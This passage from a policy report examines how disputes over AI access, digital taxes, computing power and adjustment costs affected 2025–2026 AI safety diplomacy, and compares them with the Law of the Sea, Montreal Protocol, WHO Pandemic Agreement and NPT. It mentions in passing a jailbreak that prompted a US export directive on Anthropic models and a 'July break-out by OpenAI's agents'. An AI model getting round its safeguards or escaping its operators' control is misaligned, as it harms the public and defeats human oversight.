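Private investment is even more lopsided. The previous edition of the Stanford index counted $109 billion for American AI companies in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies and $4.5 billion for British ones. The Chinese figure understates the country's total spending, much of which comes from the state. American institutions released 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15, and European institutions three.

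AI revenue is harder to break down by country, because the leading developers publish little about where their customers are. Their valuations give a rough idea of the profits investors expect. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The sovereign AI fund that India proposed that summer would be worth $5 billion, about 0.5 per cent of that. But a developer's valuation doesn't measure what its customers gain. For example, if a hospital in Nairobi pays a Californian developer for a model that reads scans, patients in Kenya benefit from the better diagnoses.

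In a model by economists at the International Monetary Fund, AI raises growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries (*The Global Impact of AI*, 2025). Rich countries have more of the office work that AI can speed up, are better prepared to adopt AI, and have easier access to it. Better preparation and access in poor countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

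At a March 2026 meeting that Brookings co-organised for seven governments, including the United States, Japan and the EU, participants stressed that AI use was spreading very unevenly between countries and between companies. They wanted better measures of how it was spreading.

### Access to models

From April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organisations worked in more than 15 countries and included power, water and health-care providers, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). In early June the EU negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. Soon afterwards Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with stronger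 safeguards, to the general public.

On Friday 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the newest version of Mythos, whether they were abroad or in Anthropic's own offices. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The US government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would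 stop almost all new releases.

G7 leaders met three days later in Evian, France. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries asked US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory and reported no agreement.

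President Emmanuel Macron of France said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep its best AI to itself, according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access was repeatedly switched on and off, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology's potential should be available to all countries, according to The National.

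Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, put more weight on reducing dependence, saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, talked about trustworthy AI and the cybersecurity of banks, telecommunications and electricity. The summary of her remarks in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) includes no request for access to American models.

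The restriction lasted less than three weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Bove put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

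The future of the trusted partners idea is less clear. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Macron expected progress on access within weeks. But the end of the controls gave the allies Fable back, without any guarantee that they could keep it, and removed the immediate need for a scheme. In Washington, "trusted partner" is also the name of a programme that gives companies early access to new models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion over who qualifies.

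The US government meanwhile took more control over access to AI models. It asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Constantin reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of organisations allowed to use their cybersecurity models (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). The White House said participation was voluntary.

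Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that such schemes would rank America's allies, allowing only some to use the strongest tools. That gives Washington influence, but it also gives its allies a reason to look elsewhere for AI. India proposed its fund after the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The EU released its plan to reduce its dependence on American technology in the same month but before the directive, so the plan can't have been a response to the directive.

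This dispute is mainly about how AI's gains are distributed. Nobody at Evian argued that models should be allowed to help hackers, and an American export control on one model would hardly have mattered there if every G7 country had its own equivalent of Mythos.

### Revenue and taxes

Companies have traditionally paid tax on profits mainly where they have offices, staff and patents. A digital company can therefore earn a great deal from a country's residents while paying little tax there. Several governments responded with digital services taxes, which apply to a company's revenue from local users. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, and Britain a 2% tax in 2020. The British tax raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 financial year.

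A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with low profit margins. Suppose two companies each have £1 billion in revenue from British users and owe £20 million in tax. A company with a profit of £300 million would lose about 7% of it, while one with a profit of £50 million would lose 40%. An AI developer that spent all its revenue on computing would pay the tax out of its investors' money. However, governments wrote most of these taxes for search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and it is uncertain how far they cover subscriptions to AI models.

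The United States objects that digital taxes fall mostly on American companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That August he threatened countries that kept digital taxes with extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. In December the US Trade Representative warned the EU of retaliation over its taxes, fines and regulations, and named European companies that could suffer, including the French AI developer Mistral.

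An OECD plan was supposed to replace these national taxes. Its first part, Pillar One, would apply to companies with global revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. Countries where the customers live could tax a quarter of the profit above that margin. For example, a company with revenue of €40 billion and a profit of €12 billion would have €8 billion of profit above the margin, and these countries would share the right to tax €2 billion of it. A country that accounted for 5% of the company's sales could tax €100 million of profit, which would raise €25 million at a 25% tax rate.

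The OECD estimated that Pillar One would reallocate the right to tax about $200 billion of profit a year and raise total tax revenue by $17 billion to $32 billion. The treaty text appeared in October 2023, but negotiators missed their mid-2024 signing deadline. The treaty can't take effect without American ratification, because the countries that ratify it must hold at least 600 of 999 points and the United States holds 486. On his first day back in office, Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States, and Pillar One has been stalled since.

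Even if Pillar One were in force, it might not raise much from AI companies. The fastest-growing developers spend so heavily that they could have large sales but profits of no more than 10% of revenue. Kenya or Brazil would then get nothing from these companies under the treaty, however many people there used their models.

The United States has protected its companies more successfully than other governments have taxed them. In January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the OECD's 15% minimum tax. Developing countries have turned to the UN, where governments are negotiating a tax convention with a separate protocol on services sold across borders. They aim to finish in 2027, but the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

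### Computing power and skills

Governments without a large AI industry mostly ask for the means to take part in it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members asked for ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. That July, the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on the same subject that China proposed and the United States supported.

India's main demand at the New Delhi summit was wider access to computing, data and models. In July 2025, Brazil hosted the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, who called for fair access to AI and for payment to the owners of the content used to train it. South Africa used its G20 presidency that year to promote an "AI for Africa" initiative, which included more computing power on the continent. Kenya, the only African member of the international evaluation network, has a national strategy that centres on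 AI skills and infrastructure.

These demands also matter for safety, because a government with few chips and specialists can't easily repeat a foreign laboratory's test, even on a model whose weights are public. It has to trust the result or ignore it. The Call for Control appeals for trusted evaluation in every region, which would help with this.

The table lists some of the main initiatives.

| Initiative | Announced | Amount | What the figure means |
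|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Development, from Britain, Canada, the US and others | Bletchley, November 2023 | £80 million | Joint funding, mainly for projects in Africa |
| Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI | Paris, February 2025 | $400 million | Initial pledges towards a goal of $2.5 billion |
| Africa AI Fund | Kigali, April 2025 | $60 billion | A goal for public, private and charitable money |
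| United Arab Emirates' initiative for Africa | Johannesburg, November 2025 | $1 billion | A pledge from one government |
| UN Global Fund on AI | New Delhi, February 2026 | $3 billion | A target set by the Secretary-General |

Adding these amounts together would be misleading, because some are goals that nobody has yet promised to fund. It is also hard to tell how much of the pledged money has reached recipients, because governments, companies and foundations don't report their payments in one place. The UN's target is about a third of one per cent of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026.

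Some developing countries are funding AI computing themselves. India's government has made more than 38,000 advanced chips available to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. The programme is serious, but one American company, xAI, had more than 100,000 such chips at a single site in 2024.

The United States shows limited interest in closing the gap through shared institutions. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Osmonbekov before the Evian summit that the US was unlikely to have much interest, if any, in G7 pledges to include developing economies. The administration prefers to sell American technology abroad, which gives buyers computing power but makes them depend on the seller.

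### Adjustment costs

The countries that profit from AI aren't necessarily the ones that bear its costs. Suppose an American insurer replaces 1,000 call-centre workers in Manila with an AI system. The insurer saves money and the developer gains a customer, while the workers lose their wages and the Philippine government has to deal with the effects. The outsourcing industry employs well over a million Filipinos, so such job losses are a serious risk for the country.

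The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, either by replacing some of the work or by making workers more productive. Governments therefore can't easily divide themselves into winners and losers, and most treat unemployment as a domestic problem.

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but 22% of the metered electricity in Ireland, where American companies run data centres that serve much of Europe. Irish households share their grid with data centres serving customers in other countries, although Ireland also collects a great deal of tax from the companies. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that G7 ministers discussed the pressure on energy grids in May 2026 and backed a tool to help small businesses check whether they were ready to use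 AI.

Compliance costs are the part of this dispute most closely tied to safety rules. Al Majalla argues that large companies can afford tests, audits and lawyers more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect the companies that already dominate. If testing a model cost $5 million, a developer with revenue of $40 billion would spend about 0.01% of its revenue, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. Exemptions can reduce the problem. California's revenue threshold, for example, exempts most of the smaller companies that European and Asian governments want to encourage.

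### Did the disputes hold up safety rules?

The best evidence that a dispute over gains blocked a safety rule would be a government that refused the rule, gave the dispute as its reason, and accepted the same rule once the others settled the dispute. No such case has come to light. Most of the evidence is timing and wording, which can show that two events are connected but not that one caused the other.

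The dispute over taxes has the weakest connection to safety texts. It most clearly affected a technology agreement that Britain and the United States signed in September 2025. The agreement promised closer work between their AI institutes, including on measuring advanced models. In December the United States suspended talks under the agreement. Press reports gave several reasons, including British food standards, online regulation and the digital services tax. British testing of American models continued after the suspension. Anthropic wrote that Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release in June 2026.

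Digital taxes also do little to explain who signed the Paris Declaration. Canada signed after giving up its digital tax under American pressure, and Britain and France signed after collecting theirs for years. The United States did not sign, but American officials had raised broader objections to international AI rules long before.

Demands for computing power and skills seem to have affected what summits discuss more than whether governments accept safety measures. The Bletchley summit focused on safety, while the New Delhi summit focused on the spread and benefits of AI. Developing countries' priorities may have caused this shift away from safety. But a new American government that preferred weaker texts took office in the same period, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

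Some evidence suggests that poorer countries will give their support without being paid first. Kenya signed the Call for Control, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, although neither text offered money or chips. Such countries might still want payment before accepting a binding rule that made their own regulators do expensive work.

The cost of adjusting to AI rules has delayed them, mostly within Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. It didn't propose delaying the duty to test frontier models. Compliance costs did more to weaken an existing law than to prevent an agreement, and they affected rules that cover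 many European companies more than rules that cover a few American companies.

The United States disliked the environmental language in the Paris summit statement of February 2025, apparently because it opposed climate policy itself rather than because of electricity costs. At Evian it accepted a text that mentioned AI's effects on labour markets.

### Two readings of Evian

Only the dispute over access shows a direct connection with safety talks. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that leaders at the Evian summit both argued about American models and promised closer coordination on AI.

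On one reading, the dispute over access hindered a safety agreement. Leaders discussed access and common principles but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. They made their promises on frontier AI in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), where they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and cybersecurity experts to share information. Nobody promised to test a model or report an incident. Bitter also quotes agreed wording on "impartial evaluations and common standards", but it isn't in the growth statement and probably comes from the leaders' separate text on protecting children online.

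On the other reading, the dispute led governments to negotiate. Macron (2026) said at his closing press conference that several democracies would build a platform for setting common standards, and that ministers would meet in September to finish the work. OpenAI's Chris Lehane hoped such standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). This is plausible because Washington would have less reason to cut off an ally that met the same security standards, but OpenAI also wanted to keep its foreign customers.

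Neither reading fits all the evidence. The G7's digital ministers had already promised further discussions about advanced AI in a declaration of 29 May, two weeks before the directive. Mythos had also alarmed governments by showing how vulnerable their systems were. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto describes the model's release and the American ban as two separate shocks before the summit. The release alone could have led to talks. As for the missing declaration, none of these accounts mentions that leaders abandoned a draft because of the access dispute. iTnews says that the American directive spurred the talks on trusted partners, but not that it produced the pledge of coordination.

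On 20 October, after the controls ended, the G7's digital ministers, including an American representative, discussed safety measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. In a statement, the chair called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The ministers considered creating a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, but did not decide to do so.

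The G7 remained interested in safety standards after Fable came back, which suggests that it didn't want them only as a way to regain access. But by October the ministers also knew about the July break-out by OpenAI's agents and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, so the talks might have continued even without the dispute over access. The dispute probably made the June discussions more urgent, but it would be hard to prove that it did more.

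The most direct interference with a safety measure came later and involved Britain. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Both governments wanted the models tested, so the dispute was about who should see them first. The United States may have had a security reason, since an unreleased model could leak, but it also had an interest in controlling a valuable American product.

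The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For at least a little over two weeks, a dispute over access had threatened to delay an ally's safety tests. The dispute also points to a weakness in the Paris Declaration, which developers signed a month later. They agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", according to the text from the Government of the Netherlands. An American company could probably cite that phrase if Washington again asked it to keep a model from foreign testers.

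Britain, Canada, France and Japan, whose leaders had all been at Evian, signed the Declaration without securing a promise of access. Its opening lines call for AI that is "widely available to all", but no signatory committed to providing models, chips or money. The four governments therefore did not make access a condition of supporting safety measures, at least in a non-binding text.

The United States is willing to join other governments when the aim is to protect its technology. In mid-November, it agreed with eight partners to safeguard AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). It had stayed out of the Paris Declaration days before.

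## Past agreements in which the division of gains was the obstacle

AI diplomacy is too recent to show how a long dispute over gains usually ends, but older negotiations can help. Governments argued for years over who would gain or pay under treaties on seabed mining, the ozone layer, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

### The Law of the Sea

In November 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, called for a new legal status for the deep seabed, as Australia's delegate recalled in the UN General Assembly (1994). The deep seabed, which is outside any country's waters, holds lumps of metal ore called manganese nodules, and many people expected companies to start mining them soon. Nearly all governments also wanted settled law for other uses of the oceans, including navigation and fishing. They negotiated these issues and seabed mining as one package and adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the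 Sea in April 1982.

Only a few industrial countries had companies able to mine the seabed. Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treated seabed minerals as the "common heritage of mankind" and would have required those companies to pay a new Seabed Authority $1 million a year for access. The Authority would have shared any surplus, giving particular consideration to developing countries. The companies would also have had to transfer technology to developing countries and to the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise. A limit on seabed production would have protected countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Canada and Chile.

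Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and Germany and Britain didn't sign it either. By 1994, 61 states had ratified the Convention, all of them developing countries except Iceland, Malta and the former Yugoslavia, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (1994). The Convention was about to take effect without the countries whose companies would do the seabed mining.

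The UN secretary-general had begun informal talks in 1990 to bring those countries in. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* describes 15 meetings on nine disputed issues. Eight of the issues concerned costs, technology, production or control of the new institutions. Governments dropped the ninth, the environment, because they no longer disagreed about it. They set only general principles for production limits, compensation and payments by miners, and left the details until mining was close.

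*The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) compares the new agreement with the objections the United States raised in 1982. The agreement removed the production ceiling, compulsory technology transfer, the annual fee and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's Council, where any three members of a four-state group of industrial countries could block most decisions. The General Assembly adopted it in July 1994, 27 years after Pardo's speech and 12 years after the Convention, by 121 votes to none with seven abstentions.

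The dispute was partly about values. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) attributes the rejection of the Convention mainly to "fundamental philosophical and ideological issues". This view deserves weight because Nandan chaired the group that negotiated the final text. American officials objected to some provisions on principle, including possible payments to national liberation movements such as the Palestine Liberation Organization. They might have objected to those payments even if no American company had wanted to mine the seabed.

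Still, the negotiating record suggests that gains and control mattered more. The 1994 agreement kept the principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind but changed the terms on money, technology and voting, and almost all the industrial countries then signed. The Soviet Union abstained in 1982, complaining that the rules on early investors favoured the United States. Russia was no longer communist in 1994, but it abstained with the same complaint about the new rules.

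By the time of the settlement, more governments favoured markets. Commercial mining also looked unlikely before the next century, so developing countries were giving up income that they no longer expected soon. Mexico told the UN General Assembly that it had agreed to revise Part XI because changed circumstances would otherwise have prevented any mining under the Convention.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it. Critics object that the Authority can still use mining proceeds to help developing countries whose exports suffer (UNCLOS Debate, *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS*).

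### The Montreal Protocol

Every country needs the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the 1980s scientists found that it was thinning because of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88% of CFCs (Pfluger, 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required cuts in CFCs and gave developing countries ten extra years to make them.

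China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol unless richer countries paid for replacing CFCs. Both used few CFCs, but they had more than a third of the world's people and were building factories. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the world's 1986 CFC production even if all four kept to the Protocol. China and India could therefore ruin the treaty by staying out. China wanted a fund financed entirely by industrial countries. India worried more about technology because it feared having to buy substitutes from a few foreign companies.

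Governments settled the dispute in London in June 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that they created a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The United States would pay a quarter, or $40 million of the first $160 million. Developing countries got seven of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and neither they nor the donors could outvote the other.

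The fund paid only "incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory planned to spend $2 million on new equipment, and equipment that worked without CFCs cost $3 million, the fund would pay the $1 million difference.

The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, had clashed with industrial countries for several days over technology. After the London meeting adopted the changes, India's representative said that the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. China's representative promised to recommend that China join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seventeen countries joined between the London meeting and the next annual meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting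 of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

The settlement came less than three years after the Protocol was signed. Money was one reason for it, and another was that members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Pfluger concludes that the payments, backed by the threat of trade sanctions, were the dominant factor in both countries' decisions, and doubts that other environmental treaties can easily reproduce this combination.

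Disagreement over who should pay delayed this agreement more than differences in values did. India argued on moral grounds that the countries that had caused the damage should pay to repair it. But that was an argument about who should bear the costs, and it would have had little force if India had been as rich as the donors and had used as many CFCs. Negotiators never settled the moral question. One major contributor said that the fund should not set a precedent for other subjects, and the amendment contains similar language.

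The payments later disappointed India. *The phase continues*, a mid-1990s article in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*, said that India had expected about $2 billion and received just over $10 million. Yet India stayed in the Protocol. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments wanted to identify dangerous pathogens sooner and get vaccines and treatments to people faster. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate an agreement. They adopted it on 20 May 2025 but still had to negotiate its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing.

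A country where an outbreak begins can help everyone by quickly sharing samples and genetic sequences, but companies elsewhere may use them to make a vaccine and sell the first doses to richer countries. Developing countries want a guaranteed share in return. Under a target in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement's annex has to turn this target into a working system.

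Governments missed their deadline of May 2026 and extended it by a year. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, said the talks could have finished sooner if negotiators had worked from those countries' proposals. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September governments were still discussing which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and what countries must do when they detect a pathogen. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. That same month, an architect of the main agreement warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

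The latest round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But governments hadn't finished the annex, and they aim to present it in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can't sign the main agreement before then, so it isn't binding on any of them five years after they decided to negotiate it.

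CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported that the United States stayed out of the final talks in 2025. The Trump administration was leaving WHO and objected to the organisation's influence over national policy, so values probably played a part. The Assembly still adopted the agreement, though without the participation of a major vaccine producer, but the dispute over the annex has kept it from taking effect anywhere.

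This is the clearest evidence among the four cases that a dispute over dividing gains can delay a safety agreement, because governments accepted the rest of the text but could not agree on the exchange of pathogens for benefits. But they may have accepted the rest partly because its wording was vague enough to hide other disagreements.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously supported an Irish proposal for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Most governments thought that a world with dozens of nuclear powers would be more dangerous for everyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, about six and a half years later, and took effect in 1970.

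The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons but required all other members to forgo them. In exchange, members without weapons would have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. During the treaty talks, countries such as Mexico pressed for stronger promises on technology, and West Germany and Italy worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

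Disputes over the division of gains explain only part of the delay before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union also spent years arguing over whether NATO allies could share control of American nuclear weapons, which was a security dispute. Despite their opposed ideologies, they eventually presented identical drafts of the treaty.

India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to others. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and France and China joined only in 1992. India presented its objection as one of principle, but it also wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons because China had them. India objected to an unequal division of military power, and would have had little basis for that objection if the treaty had required all members to disarm.

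Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later complained that others had not kept their side of the exchange. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales, and developing countries accused it of denying them technology the treaty had promised. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from a central restriction. The exemption gave India access to foreign reactors and fuel, which the treaty had offered as a reward for joining.

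Complaints about disarmament continue. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume others would keep their promises if the powers did not keep theirs, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

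Flatoff and Kimball reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United States, Britain and France have very different political values from China and Russia, and the United States and China criticised each other's nuclear policies at the same conference. But all five had an interest in avoiding new limits on their weapons.

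But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the primary cause of the failure to reach agreement in 2026, so the unfair exchange was not the final obstacle. The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran, which American and Israeli forces had attacked, refused to accept it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty weakened the bargaining position of countries without nuclear weapons by requiring them to act first. On joining, they gave up the right to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament without any deadline. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the countries without weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire.

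### The four cases compared

| Agreement | Who would gain or pay | Main hold-outs | Settlement | Time taken | What delayed it more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea, Part XI | Mining companies would pay fees and transfer technology | United States, Germany, Britain | The 1994 agreement removed most of these duties | 27 years from the first proposal, 12 from the Convention | Distribution, mixed with economic ideology |
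| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries would have to replace cheap chemicals | China, India | A fund of $160–240 million and promises on technology | Under 3 years from the Protocol | Distribution |
| Pandemic Agreement | Some countries would supply pathogens and others would profit from vaccines | No single country; vaccine producers and developing countries disagree | None yet | 5 years so far | Distribution |
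| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states would keep nuclear weapons | India, Pakistan, Israel | Promises of peaceful technology and disarmament talks | About 6½ years from the UN resolution | Security interests, including the unequal division of power |

In both the seabed and ozone cases, the countries that could ruin the agreement by staying out got much of what they wanted. These were rich countries in the seabed case and poor ones in the ozone case, so bargaining power seems to explain the settlements better than need does. The ozone dispute was also cheap to settle. A donor that paid $40 million over three years had little reason to hold out for a better deal, which fits the earlier calculation that delay grows with the difference between what a country gets by winning and what it gets by conceding.

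### How far the cases resemble AI

Private companies own most of the AI technology that other countries want, as was true of the technology in the ozone and pandemic cases. In London in 1990, a delegate from a developing country complained that rich governments passed laws to stop the transfer of ozone-damaging technology but said they couldn't guarantee the transfer of safer technology. Similarly, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models with a single directive, but it would probably need new legislation or a large payment to make a company give a model away.

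AI's concentration in a few companies also gives poorer countries less bargaining power than China and India had over CFCs. Eliminating CFCs required changes to Chinese and Indian factories, so the two countries' consent was necessary. An AI testing rule would mostly require compliance from companies in the United States and China. A country such as Sierra Leone can't demand payment by threatening to build an untested frontier model, because it lacks the means to build one. In this respect AI is more like seabed mining, where the reluctant countries already had the technology and obtained a treaty that reduced their obligations.

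AI changes much faster than any of the four subjects. The long deadlock over the seabed did little harm because no company was ready to start mining. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist twelve years before the end of 2026. Even the ozone dispute lasted about as long as governments have been holding AI summits. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty each time, and in 1990 they replaced a plan to halve CFC production with one to end it. An AI agreement could usefully let members update its tests in the same way.

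The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest comparison for AI, because sharing either technology can be dangerous. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and an AI system that is skilled with software can be used to protect computers or attack them. By contrast, giving India a safer refrigerant protected everyone, and sharing vaccines slows an epidemic. A government that refuses to share AI may be protecting people, its companies or both, and countries without the technology have trouble telling which, as they did with nuclear exports.

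A company that keeps an AI model on its own servers can withdraw access more easily than a nuclear supplier can take back a reactor. But this control leaves users dependent on the company, which worried several G7 leaders in June.

Whether the parties can divide the benefit depends on which benefit they want. The ozone fund worked from a list of costs, such as converting a factory, buying a patent or retraining workers. Governments could estimate the cost of an AI testing laboratory similarly. They could also divide computing time or tax revenue, as the stalled Pillar One treaty would divide taxable profits. Vaccine doses are easy to count, but people need them most when they are scarcest. A country that shared a strategic lead in AI equally would no longer have one, which makes such a lead similar to the status of a nuclear-armed state.

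The ozone treaty had the quickest and most successful settlement, but it is a poor model for the main AI dispute. It suits the narrower problem of helping poorer countries pay for testing and reporting.

### What four chosen cases cannot prove

These cases were chosen because governments fought over gains, so they can't show how often such fights are the main obstacle to agreement. Cases in which values were the obstacle would give a different impression. Australia and Japan, for example, are both rich democracies, but they spent decades arguing over whether people should hunt whales at all, although whaling earned Japan very little. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019.

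All four negotiations produced a text, but disputes that stopped governments from starting talks leave much less evidence, and some of those may have been about values. The times in the table depend on the starting date chosen. Four cases are also too few to separate causes that changed together, such as the spread of market ideas and the falling prospects for seabed mining.

Countries can reach agreement despite a dispute over gains. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Countries disagreed about who should cut first and who should pay. They settled the timing with different schedules. China and most developing countries would freeze their use in 2024, while India, Pakistan and several Gulf states could wait until 2028. They left the size of the payments to later meetings.

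Governments were still arguing about those payments ten years later. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, just over half of it new money. Experts had estimated that at least $1.23 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). Yet the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that global HFC production and consumption fell in 2024.

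The Kigali negotiators could leave the sums open because the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had been paying for such changes for 25 years, which gave developing countries some reason to believe that money would come. AI negotiators have no fund with a similar record.

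## Linking safety rules to shared gains, or keeping them apart

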